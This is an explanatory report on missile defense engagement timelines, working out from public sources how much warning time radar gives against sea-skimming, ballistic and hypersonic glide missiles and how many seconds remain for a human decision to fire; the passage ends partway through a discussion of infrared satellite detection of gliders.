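# Missile defense timelines and the time left for a human decision

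## The stages of a missile engagement and how a time budget is drawn up

Missile defense means finding an attacking missile in flight and stopping it before it reaches its target. Warships defend themselves against missiles that fly a few metres above the waves, army batteries protect cities and bases, and the United States keeps a small force of interceptors for use against intercontinental missiles. An interceptor is a guided missile that either rams the attacker or explodes beside it. The time available to respond starts when a sensor detects the missile and ends at the last moment an interceptor can be launched and still arrive in time. This may be minutes against a ballistic missile and well under a minute against a fast one close to the sea. Radar and computer processing and the interceptor's own flight all reduce the time left for a person to decide whether to fire.

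Governments and campaigners disagree over how far a person must approve each use of lethal force, and missile defense is a common example of a task that may be too fast for human approval. That claim can be checked case by case by working out how many seconds the other stages of the engagement leave for a decision. If they leave a minute, it is possible to require human approval of each shot, and whether to do so is a choice. If the other stages take longer than the time available, people can only decide beforehand, through the orders and settings in force when the missile appears.

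### One engagement in order

In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Ousborne divides a ship's defense into detecting, controlling and engaging. Military planners use a finer scheme, the kill chain, which covers the steps from finding a target to checking whether a weapon has destroyed it. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (2023), Johnson, Green and colleagues count 28 functions in the naval version. Nine stages are enough for a time budget, and they are easiest to see by following one anti-ship missile towards one ship.

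The ship's radar sends out pulses and detects an echo from something low over the water. The echo could come from waves, rain or birds, so the radar scans again. When a series of echoes lines up, the computer joins them into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and heading that is accurate enough to predict where it will be some seconds later. The interceptor needs that prediction because it flies to a point the missile has not yet reached. Ousborne proposed supplementing the radar with an infrared sensor that scans the horizon once a second for the heat of the missile's skin and exhaust, and a receiver that picks up the missile's own radio emissions.

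The next stage is to classify the tracked object. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine for fighting aircraft and missiles, *AFDP 3-01 Counterair*, calls for a picture of the object "sufficient to support an engagement decision". It distinguishes three levels of identification, starting with whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, then the type of aircraft or missile, then its intent. A crew may need only the first level for a sea-skimmer at three times the speed of sound, because almost nothing else flies like that. Slower tracks near a coast are harder to classify because airliners and merchant ships are all around. Johnson and colleagues cite the U.S. cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Airbus A300 airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's radar had detected the aircraft, but the crew misidentified it.

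The next stage is threat evaluation and weapon assignment, which means ranking the incoming tracks by danger and matching interceptors to them. Both steps are trivial or nearly so with a single missile, but with several the computer has to work out which will arrive first, which interceptor can reach it, and whether the ship has a radar beam free to guide another shot. Johnson and colleagues' list of 28 functions includes determining the time available, so some version of the time budget is already part of the engagement.

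The next stage is permission to fire, which comes from the person who holds weapons release authority. Rules of engagement, the directives that set out when forces may start or continue fighting, limit that person's choice, though another U.S. Air Force doctrine text treats self-defense as a right inherent in all such rules, one that may or may not extend to defending others. Permission can also be given before an attack begins through pre-delegation, which gives a lower commander, or a system's settings, authority to fire. Weapons free is the status in which a crew or a system may fire at any threat that meets set criteria.

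Ousborne expected ships in crowded waters to rely on this kind of advance permission, with operators tailoring the system through doctrine written beforehand instead of reacting to each threat in real time. Johnson and colleagues observe, however, that functions with more decision risk often need a human user. The two observations conflict at this stage. Ousborne describes firing a missile as essentially irrevocable, which makes it the riskiest step in the chain, and it comes when much of the time has already gone. A decoy commits the ship to far less. Ousborne points out that a crew can launch one in response to a hostile targeting radar while it waits to see whether a missile follows.

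Launch adds small delays while the interceptor warms up, takes in its target data and, on many ships, climbs out of a vertical tube and tips over towards the threat. The interceptor then needs fly-out time, the time to travel from launcher to intercept point. Many ship-launched interceptors home on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target, so the ship must hold a beam on the target during the last part of the flight, and the number of beams limits how many incoming missiles it can engage at once. A laser has negligible fly-out time but needs dwell time, the seconds its beam must stay on one spot to destroy the target.

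Finally, the sensors check whether the intercept succeeded. In shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires one interceptor, waits for that check, and fires again only after a miss. In salvo fire, the crew fires two or more interceptors at one target without waiting for a result, which saves seconds but empties the magazine faster.

### The budget as a subtraction

Suppose a missile flies straight at a ship at 0.5 km/s and the radar first detects it 42 km away. The warning time, from first detection to impact, is 84 s. The defender cannot use all of it, because an intercept very close to the ship can still damage it; Ousborne lists debris impact among the risks of very short-range intercepts. The keep-out range is the closest distance at which an intercept still protects the target. If it is 2 km, the missile reaches it after 80 s. An interceptor that averages 0.85 km/s needs 2.4 s to cover those 2 km,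 so it must launch within 77.6 s of detection. The engagement window is the time from first detection to that latest useful launch.

Tracking, classification, threat evaluation, weapon assignment and launch preparation use up part of the window. Their total is the machine time, here 8 s. The rest, 69.6 s, is the human remainder, the most a person can take to decide. In general:

human remainder = (time for the missile to reach keep-out range) − (fly-out time to that range) − (machine time)

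For a missile that comes straight in at constant speed, this becomes

H = (D − K)/v − K/u − M

where D is the distance at first detection, K the keep-out range, v the missile's speed, u the interceptor's average speed and M the machine time.

Doubling the missile's speed to 1 km/s halves the time it takes to reach the keep-out range, from 80 s to 40 s. The fly-out and machine times don't change, so the remainder drops by 57%, from 69.6 s to 29.6 s. These fixed times take up a larger share of the budget as the missile gets faster, and at some speed they use all of it. A negative remainder means that even instant approval would put the intercept inside the keep-out range.

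The US National Research Council's *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) uses the same arithmetic to examine how vulnerable fast missiles are to air defenses. It assumes a fixed reaction time for a hypothetical defender, writes the ranges of the target and the interceptor as functions of time, and solves for the farthest point at which the two could meet. A budget for human decisions instead fixes the nearest tolerable meeting point and solves for the delay.

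The committee's version shows how delay brings the intercept closer. For a missile that flies straight in, an interceptor that leaves T seconds after detection meets it at a distance of u(D − vT)/(u + v). In the first example, a launch after the 8 s of machine time alone gives an intercept about 24 km out. If an officer takes another 30 s, the intercept moves in to about 14.5 km, or some 315 m closer for each second of delay. If the officer uses all 69.6 s, the interceptor meets the missile at 2 km and there is no time for a second shot. The human remainder is therefore an upper limit, and most commanders would want to decide well before they reach it, because an early first shot leaves time to check the result and shoot again.

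The subtraction also assumes that each stage begins when the last one ends, but Johnson and colleagues stress that kill chain functions overlap and repeat. An officer who watches a track form can start to think before the computer has finished with it. The subtraction leaves out that time and counts only the time for a decision on the finished picture. It also does not show whether the interceptor would hit. The National Research Council committee made the same reservation about its own fly-out curves, which show where an interceptor can arrive, while its effectiveness has to be calculated separately.

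### How far a radar can see

D, the distance at first detection, does more than any other input to set the result for a low-flying missile, and for such a missile the curve of the Earth usually limits it. The radar horizon is the distance beyond which that curve hides a low target from a radar. A common approximation is

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in metres.

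The farthest useful ray just grazes the sea, so one square root gives the distance from the radar to the grazing point and the other gives the distance from there to the target. For a radar at 20 m and a missile at 5 m, these distances are 18.4 km and 9.2 km, or 27.6 km in all.

The factor 4.12 is based on the assumption that radio waves bend slightly downwards in the lower atmosphere, which lets a radar see a little past the straight-line horizon. The Naval Postgraduate School's course notes, *Basic Refraction Principles*, explain the usual shortcut of treating the Earth's radius as four-thirds of its real value and drawing the rays as straight lines. The distance to the horizon is then the square root of twice the product of the height and this enlarged radius. With heights and distances in kilometres, this gives a factor of about 130, or roughly 4.1 if the heights are in metres. RF Cafe's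 engineering reference page, *Radar Horizon Line of Sight*, gives constants of 1.23 for radar and 1.06 for a true line of sight, with heights in feet and distances in nautical miles. Bending thus adds about 16 percent to the distance. Without it, the 27.6 km would shrink to about 24 km.

For very high targets, the formula overestimates the distance at which the radar can see them. The four-thirds rule in effect assumes that air bends the ray as strongly at 30 km as at sea level. Real air thins roughly exponentially with height, so nearly all the bending happens in the lowest few kilometres. For a target at 30 km and the same 20 m radar, the formula gives 732 km, while a perfectly straight ray would give about 634 km. The true distance lies between the two.

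At such distances, the radar's power usually limits detection before the horizon does. Detection range grows only with the fourth root of a target's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it appears on radar. The National Research Council committee's hypothetical radar could detect a target of one square metre at 160 nautical miles (296 km), but a target of a hundredth of a square metre at only 94 km.

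Weather can also change the low-altitude figure. Humidity affects the bending of radar rays most, and over the sea it sometimes falls so sharply with height that the rays curve down as fast as the Earth's surface does and stay trapped in a layer called a duct. Radar ranges inside and below that layer can increase greatly. According to the Naval Postgraduate School notes, real conditions are rarely average and may differ greatly from the standard atmosphere, so 27.6 km is a best guess for an ordinary day. Sea clutter and a small radar cross-section can reduce the actual detection distance below that.

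### Four reference cases

Four notional attacks cover the main types of threat and are held fixed so that their results can be compared. In each, the defender is the same ship, with a radar 20 m above the water, an interceptor that averages 0.85 km/s (about Mach 2.5 at sea level), a delay of 8 s from detection to launch, and a keep-out range of 2 km. The 8 s is the reaction time the National Research Council committee assumed for its hypothetical system, and the budget counts all of it as machine time.

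| Case | Missile | Height | Speed | Usual limit on first detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 5 m | Mach 0.85, about 0.29 km/s | Radar horizon, 27.6 km |
| B | Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 5 m | Mach 3, about 1.02 km/s | Radar horizon, 27.6 km |
| C | Anti-ship ballistic missile from 300 km away | High arc | Changes during flight | Radar power and search pattern |
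| D | Hypersonic glide vehicle | About 30 km | 2.4 km/s | Radar power and the glider's cross-section |

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water to stay below the radar horizon for as long as possible. Cases A and B differ only in speed, so any difference in their results is due to speed. An anti-ship ballistic missile follows a high arc and steers onto the ship as it descends. Because its height and speed keep changing, this report defines the case by its launch distance. A hypersonic glide vehicle has no engine. After a rocket releases it, it glides and manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere at speeds above Mach 5. The speed in Case D matches that of the fastest missile in the National Research Council committee's analysis, which flew at Mach 8 at an altitude of about 35 km.

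Several of these simplifications favour one side. Assuming a constant average speed favours the interceptor at short range, because it starts from rest. Even at a steady 30 g it would need about 3.7 s to cover the 2 km, but the budget allows 2.4 s. In Case D the same assumption favours the glider, which slows in the thicker air as it dives to hit a ship. Each case also has only one missile, although Johnson and colleagues include the number of simultaneous threats among the factors that set the time for each function.

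All the inputs are public and simplified. Governments classify the real detection ranges, reaction times and interceptor speeds, and the National Research Council committee had to estimate the air defense system in its analysis from open literature. The method and the size of the margin therefore matter more than any single result. An error of three seconds in machine time makes little difference when a minute is left, but when only five seconds are left it can determine whether a person has any part in the decision.

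## Warning time against sea-skimming missiles

If a ship's radar detects a missile the moment it rises over the horizon, the warning time is the horizon distance divided by the missile's speed. For the reference ship, whose horizon distance is 27.6 km, that is about 96 s in Case A (Mach 0.85) and about 27 s in Case B (Mach 3). Under ordinary conditions, these are the longest warning times the ship's radar can give, and the actual times are often shorter.

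### How height and speed change the result

The table starts from the reference heights and then changes one of them at a time. It also includes Mach 2.2, the low-altitude speed of the Russian Moskit missile.

| Radar height | Missile height | Horizon | Warning at Mach 0.85 | Warning at Mach 2.2 | Warning at Mach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 5 m | 27.6 km | 96 s | 37 s | 27 s |
| 10 m | 5 m | 22.2 km | 77 s | 30 s | 22 s |
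| 40 m | 5 m | 35.3 km | 122 s | 47 s | 35 s |
| 20 m | 2 m | 24.3 km | 84 s | 32 s | 24 s |
| 20 m | 15 m | 34.4 km | 119 s | 46 s | 34 s |

Missile speed has the largest effect on warning time. Increasing it from Mach 0.85 to Mach 3 cuts the warning by 72% at any height. Height matters less because of the square roots in the horizon formula. Raising the mast from 10 m to 40 m lengthens the warning by only 59%. One extra metre on a 20 m mast adds about 1.6 s of warning against Case A and less than half a second against Case B, so proposals to raise the radar usually involve aircraft.

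If the missile drops from 5 m to 4 m, the ship's horizon shortens by about 1 km, roughly twice what an extra metre of mast would add. Waves limit how low a missile can fly. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gave the altitude of contemporary sea-skimmers as 2 to 5 m and forecast no change by 2020. A rough sea forces missiles to fly higher, which gives the ship a little more warning, but the waves also produce more unwanted radar echoes.

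All these figures assume a constant speed. Some missiles cruise below the speed of sound and sprint only near the end, so their warning times fall between the two cases.

### Where "25 to 60 seconds" comes from

Reference works often put a warship's warning time against a sea-skimming missile at 25 to 60 s. This estimate goes back at least to *Sunburns, Yakhonts, Alfas and the Region* (Kopp, 2000), a magazine article about Russian exports to Asia. Kopp applied it only to the Moskit missile, flying low at Mach 2.2 and coming into view 15 to 25 nautical miles (28 to 46 km) from the ship.

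The upper figure follows from those inputs, since 46 km at Mach 2.2 takes about 62 s, but the lower one is too short. At Mach 2.2 the missile needs 37 s to cover 28 km, and it would have to fly at about Mach 3.3 to cover that distance in 25 s. Kopp gives the Moskit's high-altitude speed as Mach 3, which would cover 28 km in 27 s, so he may have mixed the two flight profiles. Later in the article he gives 50 to 60 s for the Moskit and the similar Yakhont, and 37 to 46 s for the Alfa, whose last stage flies at Mach 2.9. These times fit his speeds, with detection at 20 to 25 nautical miles.

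Kopp's detection distances favor the ship. A radar would have to be about 45 m above the water to detect a missile flying at 5 m from 20 nautical miles away, and about 80 m to detect it from 25. Kopp says the distance depends on the sea state and the heights of the antennas and the missile, but he doesn't give the heights he used. He also treats an alarm from a receiver that picks up the missile's own radar as equal to a radar track. His wider argument was that Australia should rely on fighters with tanker support instead of expensive air-defense ships, so he had no obvious reason to overstate what the ships could do.

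The 25 to 60 s range roughly covers supersonic missiles, and a ship with an ordinary mast will be nearer the lower end when the missile flies at Mach 3. The range is too short for subsonic missiles, since even the ship with the 10 m mast in the table has 77 s against a missile at Mach 0.85.

Another published figure for the Alfa, which NATO calls the SS-N-27 Sizzler, is much shorter because it covers only the missile's final run. RANE's *United States* (2008), an analysis of supersonic anti-ship missiles, describes the missile flying about 20 feet above the sea at Mach 3 and covering its last 10 miles in just over 20 s. The warning time would be longer, because a ship with a 20 m mast could see a missile at that height from more than 28 km. Kopp applied the missile's top speed to the whole distance from the horizon, although he describes it as starting its approach below the speed of sound.

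### Where "as little as 10 seconds" comes from

The shortest official figure comes from an April 2021 US Navy request for research proposals, *Extending the Surveillance Horizon for Improved Ship Self-Defense Against Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, reproduced on the contracting database HigherGov. The Navy writes that low-flying missiles provide "as little as 10 seconds (s) of flight time above the ship's radar horizon". The request concerns hypersonic cruise missiles, which have engines and fly faster than Mach 5. The Navy adds only that some supersonic missiles present similar challenges.

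It gives neither a speed nor a height. For the reference ship to have 10 s of warning against a missile flying at 5 m, the missile would have to average 2.76 km/s, or about Mach 8. With a radar at only 10 m, the required speed falls to Mach 6.5. At Mach 5, the reference ship would still have 16 s.

A missile flying at Mach 8 a few metres above the sea is a severe assumption. Air pressure on a missile grows with the square of its speed, so at the same height it is about seven times greater at Mach 8 than at Mach 3. The War Zone (2023) reported a claim that Russia's Zircon missile reaches Mach 9 in terminal flight, but added that the weapon's maturity was unclear. The Navy cites one article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine and two in the general press as its sources for the threat. It was trying to justify work on an airborne radar, and assuming a worst case strengthens the argument for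 that work.

The meaning of the Navy's figure has changed slightly with repetition. ARTEMIS, Inc. (2021), a company that proposed a radar in response, wrote that a ship's radar may detect such a missile as little as 10 s before impact. The Navy was describing the time the missile spends above the horizon, which is the most warning the radar could give. Late detection can reduce the warning to 10 s even for much slower missiles. A Mach 3 missile, for example, is 10 s from impact if the radar first detects it about 10 km from the ship, 17 km after it comes over the horizon.

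### Why detection often comes later than the horizon allows

Each kilometre by which detection falls short of the horizon shortens the warning time by 3.5 s against Case A and 1 s against Case B. Sea clutter, the radar echoes from waves, is one of the main causes of late detection. A radar pulse hits the water around the missile as well as the missile itself, and the echoes from both arrive together. More transmitter power strengthens both echoes, so it doesn't solve the problem alone. The radar has to separate them by speed, using the frequency shift in the echo from a fast-approaching object.

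The sea also weakens the missile's echo. Part of each pulse reaches the missile directly and part bounces off the water first. Reflection at a shallow angle inverts the wave, and near the horizon the two paths are almost equal in length, so the direct and reflected waves largely cancel. A missile just above the horizon therefore returns much less energy than it would at the same distance high in the sky.

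A small radar signature can shorten the warning further. The National Research Council's 2001 committee put the head-on radar cross-section of missiles then in service at between a tenth and a thousandth of a square metre, and projected a hundredth to a ten-thousandth for 2020. The hypothetical radar in the Council's 1998 study would detect a missile with a cross-section of a thousandth of a square metre at about 53 km in open sky, well beyond the horizon. At 27.6 km the echo would be about 13 times as strong as the radar needs, but clutter and cancellation can use up that margin. Stealthy shaping pushes missiles toward a ten-thousandth of a square metre, where the margin is only about 1.3 and almost any loss would delay detection.

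Sea-skimming missiles are harder to detect near coasts, because land returns much stronger echoes than open water and can hide a missile that approaches with hills behind it. Ousborne warned in 1993 that the combination of clutter near land and sea-skimming missiles could overburden many of the Navy's existing sensors. He also pointed to the threat from jammers on shore and from launchers on trucks and patrol boats, which can fire and move away. He called for more radiated power, larger antennas, more flexible pulse patterns and better signal processing.

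Terrain can hide a missile. If one comes out from behind a headland 10 km away, the ship has at most 35 s if the missile is flying at Mach 0.85 and 10 s if it is flying at Mach 3, however good the ship's radar. Subsonic missiles can also get close. In January 2024, one came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* in the Red Sea.

Then the radar has to confirm that the echo is real. If its antenna turns once every 4 s and the computer needs three echoes in a row to declare a track, the third echo comes 8 s after the first. In that time a Mach 3 missile flies 8.2 km, 30% of the distance from the horizon to the ship. A sensor that scans once a second, like the infrared scanner Ousborne proposed, would need 2 s. Radars that steer their beams electronically can recheck a possible target without waiting for an antenna to turn.

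The time spent confirming a track counts as machine time and is included in the reference allowance of 8 s. A slow radar could use the whole allowance before the crew sees anything. But if the first echo is too weak for the radar to detect, the warning time itself is shorter, and no later stage can recover the lost time.

According to the 2001 committee, as missiles fly faster and lower and become harder to see, a ship first loses the option of shoot-look-shoot and eventually cannot fire a useful shot at all. The committee judged that ships could still fire a useful shot against most missiles of its day. Unless ships gained raised sensors or much better defenses, it expected that they generally could not do so against missiles with the features it projected for 2020, and that crews would have to depend on jamming and decoys.

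### The GQM-163 target and what the public record shows

Navies can test part of this with a target that flies like the real threat. The US Navy uses the GQM-163A Coyote, an expendable, ramjet-powered missile that is launched from land and carries no warhead. According to *GQM-163A Supersonic Sea Skimming Target (SSST)*, a page from NAVAIR, the Navy command that buys it, the Coyote cruises at Mach 2.6 at 50 feet (15 m) and descends to 13 feet (4 m) for its final run at the same speed. It can also climb to 52,000 feet and dive on the ship. Flight International reported that during development a Coyote exceeded 11 g in manoeuvres and passed within 20 m of a remotely controlled ship.

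The reference ship gets about 39 s of warning if a Coyote is still at its cruising height when it comes over the horizon, and about 30 s if it has already descended. The shorter time is only 3 s more than in Case B, so the Coyote is a fair stand-in for a supersonic sea-skimmer. It tests both the radar's ability to find a low, fast object in clutter and the interceptor's ability to hit it.

Most close-in engagements are too dangerous to test on crewed ships, according to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2015). The Navy instead uses an unmanned, remotely controlled vessel fitted with the radars, weapons and combat systems of only some of its ships. The office considered computer models useful but wrote that they had failed to reproduce the results of many of these tests. Evidence about the final seconds, when late detection matters most, therefore depends on a small number of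 real firings.

The public record of those firings is thin. In fiscal year 2003, before the Coyote was available, DOT&E could not judge the Evolved SeaSparrow, a ship's self-defense interceptor, because the targets then in use performed poorly. Tests had shown that it could stop a low, subsonic missile that did not manoeuvre, but had not shown that it could stop a manoeuvring supersonic one. In fiscal year 2008 DOT&E still called its effectiveness undetermined against a single manoeuvring supersonic sea-skimmer and against a stream of them. In fiscal year 2016 the Navy postponed tests of a newer version of Aegis, the combat system on its destroyers and cruisers, against supersonic sea-skimming targets. The reasons DOT&E listed included a shortage of Coyotes, schedule and weather.

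In November 2016 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the Navy to fund an unmanned test ship with Aegis and the accompanying targets. The Navy complied at first but later removed all the funding, according to Defense Daily's account of the test office's 2017 annual report.

In an exercise off Virginia on 27 March 2023, the cruiser *Philippine Sea* and the destroyer *Mason* fired SM-2 interceptors at a Coyote target, and infrared footage appears to show both hitting it. The War Zone's report on the footage does not give the distance at which the ships first detected the target or the time the crews took to fire. The exercise was part of a training programme, so the crews presumably expected an attack at some point that day. It is good evidence that two ships together can hit such a target, but it reveals little about how much warning a surprised crew would have.

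In March 2024 the Navy programme's manager told Richard Scott of Janes that he wanted a Coyote that could cruise higher, dive more steeply and manoeuvre more sharply. Those changes would make the target harder to track and hit but would not shorten the warning time on a sea-skimming run, which depends on the target's speed and height above the water.

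## Warning time against ballistic missiles and hypersonic gliders

A ballistic missile, unlike a sea-skimming one, climbs to tens or hundreds of kilometres, where radar can detect it for much of its flight. The warning time therefore depends mostly on how far the missile travels and how powerful the radar is. Hypersonic gliders fly lower than ballistic missiles but far higher than sea-skimmers, and analysts disagree about how much less warning they give than ballistic missiles.

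### Flight times by range

A ballistic missile's motor burns for the first part of the flight, and then the missile coasts under gravity. The path that needs the least speed to cover a given distance is called the minimum-energy trajectory. The table gives results for that path, assuming a round Earth without air. The last column shows how long the missile stays above the horizon of a radar at the target. Real flights last somewhat longer because a missile takes time to build up speed.

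| Distance | Range class | Peak height | Flight time | Speed at arrival | Time above the target's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km | Short | 75 km | 4 min | 1.7 km/s | 4 min |
| 1,000 km | Short to medium | 240 km | 8 min | 3.0 km/s | 7 min |
| 3,000 km | Medium to intermediate | 650 km | 15 min | 4.9 km/s | 12 min |
| 5,500 km | Intermediate to intercontinental | 1,040 km | 22 min | 6.1 km/s | 14 min |
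| 10,000 km | Intercontinental | 1,320 km | 32 min | 7.2 km/s | 11 min |

An intercontinental missile spends 3 to 5 minutes in boost, while its motors burn, then 20 to 30 minutes in midcourse, coasting through space. Re-entry, the fall through the atmosphere, takes about one minute. Infrared satellites can detect the flame during boost, so a country that has them gets close to the full half hour of warning. A radar at the target gives about 11 minutes of warning against a missile fired from 10,000 km away, because the Earth's curvature blocks its view until the missile has passed its peak. Radars nearer the launch site detect it earlier.

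An attacker can also choose a depressed trajectory, a lower and shorter path that needs more speed for the same distance. This trajectory cuts the flight time and the time the missile spends above the horizon.

### Case C: a ballistic missile from 300 km

Over 300 km the Earth is nearly flat, so the missile's launch speed is about √(gR), its flight time √(2R/g) and its peak height R/4, where R is the distance and g is gravity. These formulas give 1.7 km/s, 247 s and 75 km. Wright and Tracy use the same quarter-of-range rule in *Hypersonic Weapons*, a 2023 study of gliders and missile defenses, and add that missiles with ranges under 400 km never leave the atmosphere. Without drag, the missile would arrive at its launch speed. Drag slows it as it falls through the last 30 km of thicker air, which takes about half a minute, so it arrives a little later.

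The missile clears the reference ship's horizon when it is about 5 km up, so the horizon hides only the start of the flight. A strong radar that is already searching the right part of the sky could give almost 4 minutes of warning. The missile covers the last 2 km in 1.2 s and the interceptor needs 2.4 s to reach that distance, which leaves an engagement window of about 240 s. If the radar first detects the missile at its peak, the warning is 124 s and the window is 120 s, half as long, even though the missile has been above the horizon since early in its flight.

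### Case D: a glider seen at 500 km

A glider launches on the same kind of rocket as a ballistic missile and coasts briefly above the atmosphere. It then re-enters early, pulls up into level flight and glides until it dives on the target. A slower glider flies lower because it needs denser air to hold it up. Wright and Tracy calculate that a typical glider flies at 28 km at Mach 5 and at 38 km at Mach 10. The glider in Case D, at Mach 8 and 30 km, is on the low side of that range, as a heavy, compact vehicle would be.

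A ground radar detects a glider much later than a ballistic warhead of equal range because the glider flies lower. The Case D glider rises above the ship's horizon roughly 700 km away, while a ballistic missile fired from 1,000 km away does so within the first minute of flight.

Case D assumes that a powerful radar first detects the glider at 500 km. At 2.4 km/s, the warning time is 208 s, and the engagement window, after the same two deductions, is about 205 s. If the radar first detects the glider at 300 km, the warning time drops to 125 s. That is still longer than the 96 s the ship has against the subsonic sea-skimmer in Case A, which flies at an eighth of the Mach 8 glider's speed.

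Case D assumes a constant speed, which overstates how fast the glider travels even before its final dive. Generating lift also creates drag, which slows the glider. At a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, which is good for a hypersonic vehicle, the drag from holding up the glider's weight slows it by about 3.5 m/s every second. Over 500 km its speed would fall from 2.4 to about 1.5 km/s, and it would take about 255 s to arrive. Once the radar has found the glider, the defender would therefore have about 47 s more than the 208 s estimated in Case D.

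### Whether gliders arrive sooner

*Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (Acton, 2015) introduced the simple model that much of the later public work builds on. Acton assumed that a glider settles into its glide without bouncing on the atmosphere, and fitted the model to Pentagon data from test flights of the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2 (HTV-2), an experimental American glider. The fit gave a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6. He then used the model to calculate tactical warning time, the warning a country under attack would get once the weapon was in flight.

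*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) uses Acton's values for the glider but replaces his glide formulas with a step-by-step simulation. It compares a 1,000 kg glider with a 1,000 kg ballistic warhead on the same rocket, the Minotaur IV, so that differences between rockets don't affect the result. The glider starts gliding 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km/s. Drag slows it for the rest of the flight, and a glider that starts at 6 km/s has lost half its speed after 6,000 km.

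In their results, the glider is slower than a ballistic warhead on a depressed trajectory and modestly faster than one on a minimum-energy trajectory. The standard glide equation supports the second result. To reach a target 8,100 km away, the glider glides for 5,000 km, which takes about 16 minutes, so the whole flight takes about 26 minutes. The minimum-energy warhead takes at least 28 minutes.

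A glider saves a few minutes compared with an ordinary ballistic flight. Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders will not shorten delivery times between the United States, Russia and China, which is right if the attacker would otherwise use depressed trajectories.

Their 2023 paper applies the method to ranges up to a few thousand kilometres and speeds of Mach 5 to 12. It compares gliders with manoeuvring re-entry vehicles, which are ballistic warheads that steer as they fall, and finds that the re-entry vehicles match or beat gliders in many cases because they meet less drag. The one clear advantage of gliders is that they can reach a given distance from a lower starting speed, so they may need a smaller rocket, which helps if an aircraft or a submarine has to carry it.

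The time difference between gliders and ballistic missiles is small at these ranges. A glider that could hold 2.4 km/s for a full 1,000 km would take 7 minutes, and an ordinary ballistic missile takes just under 8. A subsonic cruise missile needs almost an hour, which may explain some of the talk of gliders' unmatched speed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on boost-glide weapons likewise describes gliders as far quicker than aircraft and cruise missiles, but no faster than a ballistic re-entry vehicle.

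### The case that radars see them too late

The best argument that gliders cut warning time is that radar detects them later than ballistic missiles, even when flight times are equal. Most countries have no early-warning satellites of their own, and a ship or army battery depends largely on radar for the track it fires on. For these defenders, warning effectively begins when the missile comes over the horizon, and a glider stays below the horizon for most of its flight.

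The most commonly cited warning time comes from a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Space Symposium 365's *Strikes in Ukraine Spotlight U.S., European Deficits in Hypersonic Arms Race* reports that the study found national leaders could have "as little as six minutes warning", about a quarter of the warning they would have of an intercontinental missile strike.

Six minutes of warning is a sound figure for a radar at the target. A glider with a range of about 3,000 km would come over the horizon roughly 700 km away and cover that distance at an average of about 2 km/s, in just under six minutes. The table gives 12 minutes for a ballistic missile of that range, so the glider halves the radar warning. The loss is larger at intercontinental range. After 6,000 km of glide, a glider of the HTV-2 type flies at about 3 km/s and 35 km altitude, and it would be in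 view of a radar at the target for only about the last four minutes. A ballistic warhead that had flown the same total distance, about 9,000 km, would be in view for 12 minutes.

The ratio of one to four is less sound. It implies about 24 minutes of warning for the ballistic missile, far more than a radar at the target can provide, so the figure must include warning from satellites or distant radars. A country with satellites would also see the glider's rocket, so the comparison counts sensors for the ballistic missile that it leaves out for the glider.

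A single ship may get as much warning of a glider as of a ballistic missile, because its radar's range is often limited by power rather than line of sight. Suppose the ship can detect either weapon at 500 km. A ballistic missile fired from 1,000 km away is then a little past its peak and about 205 s from impact, while the Case D glider is 208 s from impact. The glider's low flight reduces warning time only for radars that can detect targets well beyond 500 km, namely large early-warning radars on land.

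Wright and Tracy, although sceptical of the weapons, make another point that supports the Pentagon's view. The interceptors that the United States built to hit warheads in space, the Ground-Based Interceptor and the Navy's SM-3, cannot engage anything below about 100 km because the air would heat their sensors too much. THAAD, an army system for higher intercepts near the target, cannot intercept below about 40 km. A glider slower than Mach 10 flies below the reach of all three. A defender may therefore know that the glider is coming but have to wait until it is within reach of shorter-range interceptors, which shortens the engagement window without changing the warning time.

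Military officials have mostly praised gliders as weapons for their own side. Sayler's *Hypersonic Weapons*, a background report for the US Congress, quotes General John Hyten, a former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who valued gliders as "responsive, long-range, strike options" against distant, defended or time-critical targets when other forces are unavailable. His argument depends on gliders being prompt and hard to stop, but not on their being faster than ballistic missiles.

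Hays (2025) writes in *Strategic Implications of Hypersonic Attacks from Space* that hypersonic systems "compress decision timelines to mere seconds". That could be true of a hypersonic cruise missile flying a few metres above the sea, or of a glider that radar detects only in its final dive. But a glider at an altitude of 30 km leaves more than three minutes if a good radar detects it on time, and the country operating the radar may have learned of the launch even earlier.

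### What infrared satellites can see

Analysts agree that satellites can detect a glider's launch, but disagree about whether they can follow the glider after its rocket burns out. Gliders ride on large rockets, and Tracy and Wright point out that American satellites routinely detected much smaller Iraqi Scud missiles in the war of 1990–91.

A glider's skin reaches well over 1,000 °C, and satellites can detect its infrared glow. Tracy and Wright calculated this brightness in kilowatts per steradian, the power emitted in a given direction. They compared it with public estimates of the dimmest source that two American satellite systems could detect, each in its own band of wavelengths. The thresholds are about 20 for the older Defense Support Program and 6 for the newer Space-Based Infrared System. A glider starting at 6 km/s stayed above the older system's threshold for 19 minutes, over about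 three quarters of its maximum glide range, and above the newer one's for essentially the whole glide.

Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission From a Generic Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, disputed the brightness. They simulated the airflow around the same shape in detail and found three problems in the earlier work:

- The heating calculation implied that the nose pointed only 5.5 degrees above the direction of flight. At that angle the shape has a lift-to-drag ratio of 0.4 and could not stay up. Its best angle is 14 degrees, which shelters the upper surface from the flow.
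- The heating formula rested on two Space Shuttle cases and overestimated the temperature.
- The vehicle had too little drag for its weight, which made it glide at about 50 km when it should have been at 57 km, in thinner air.

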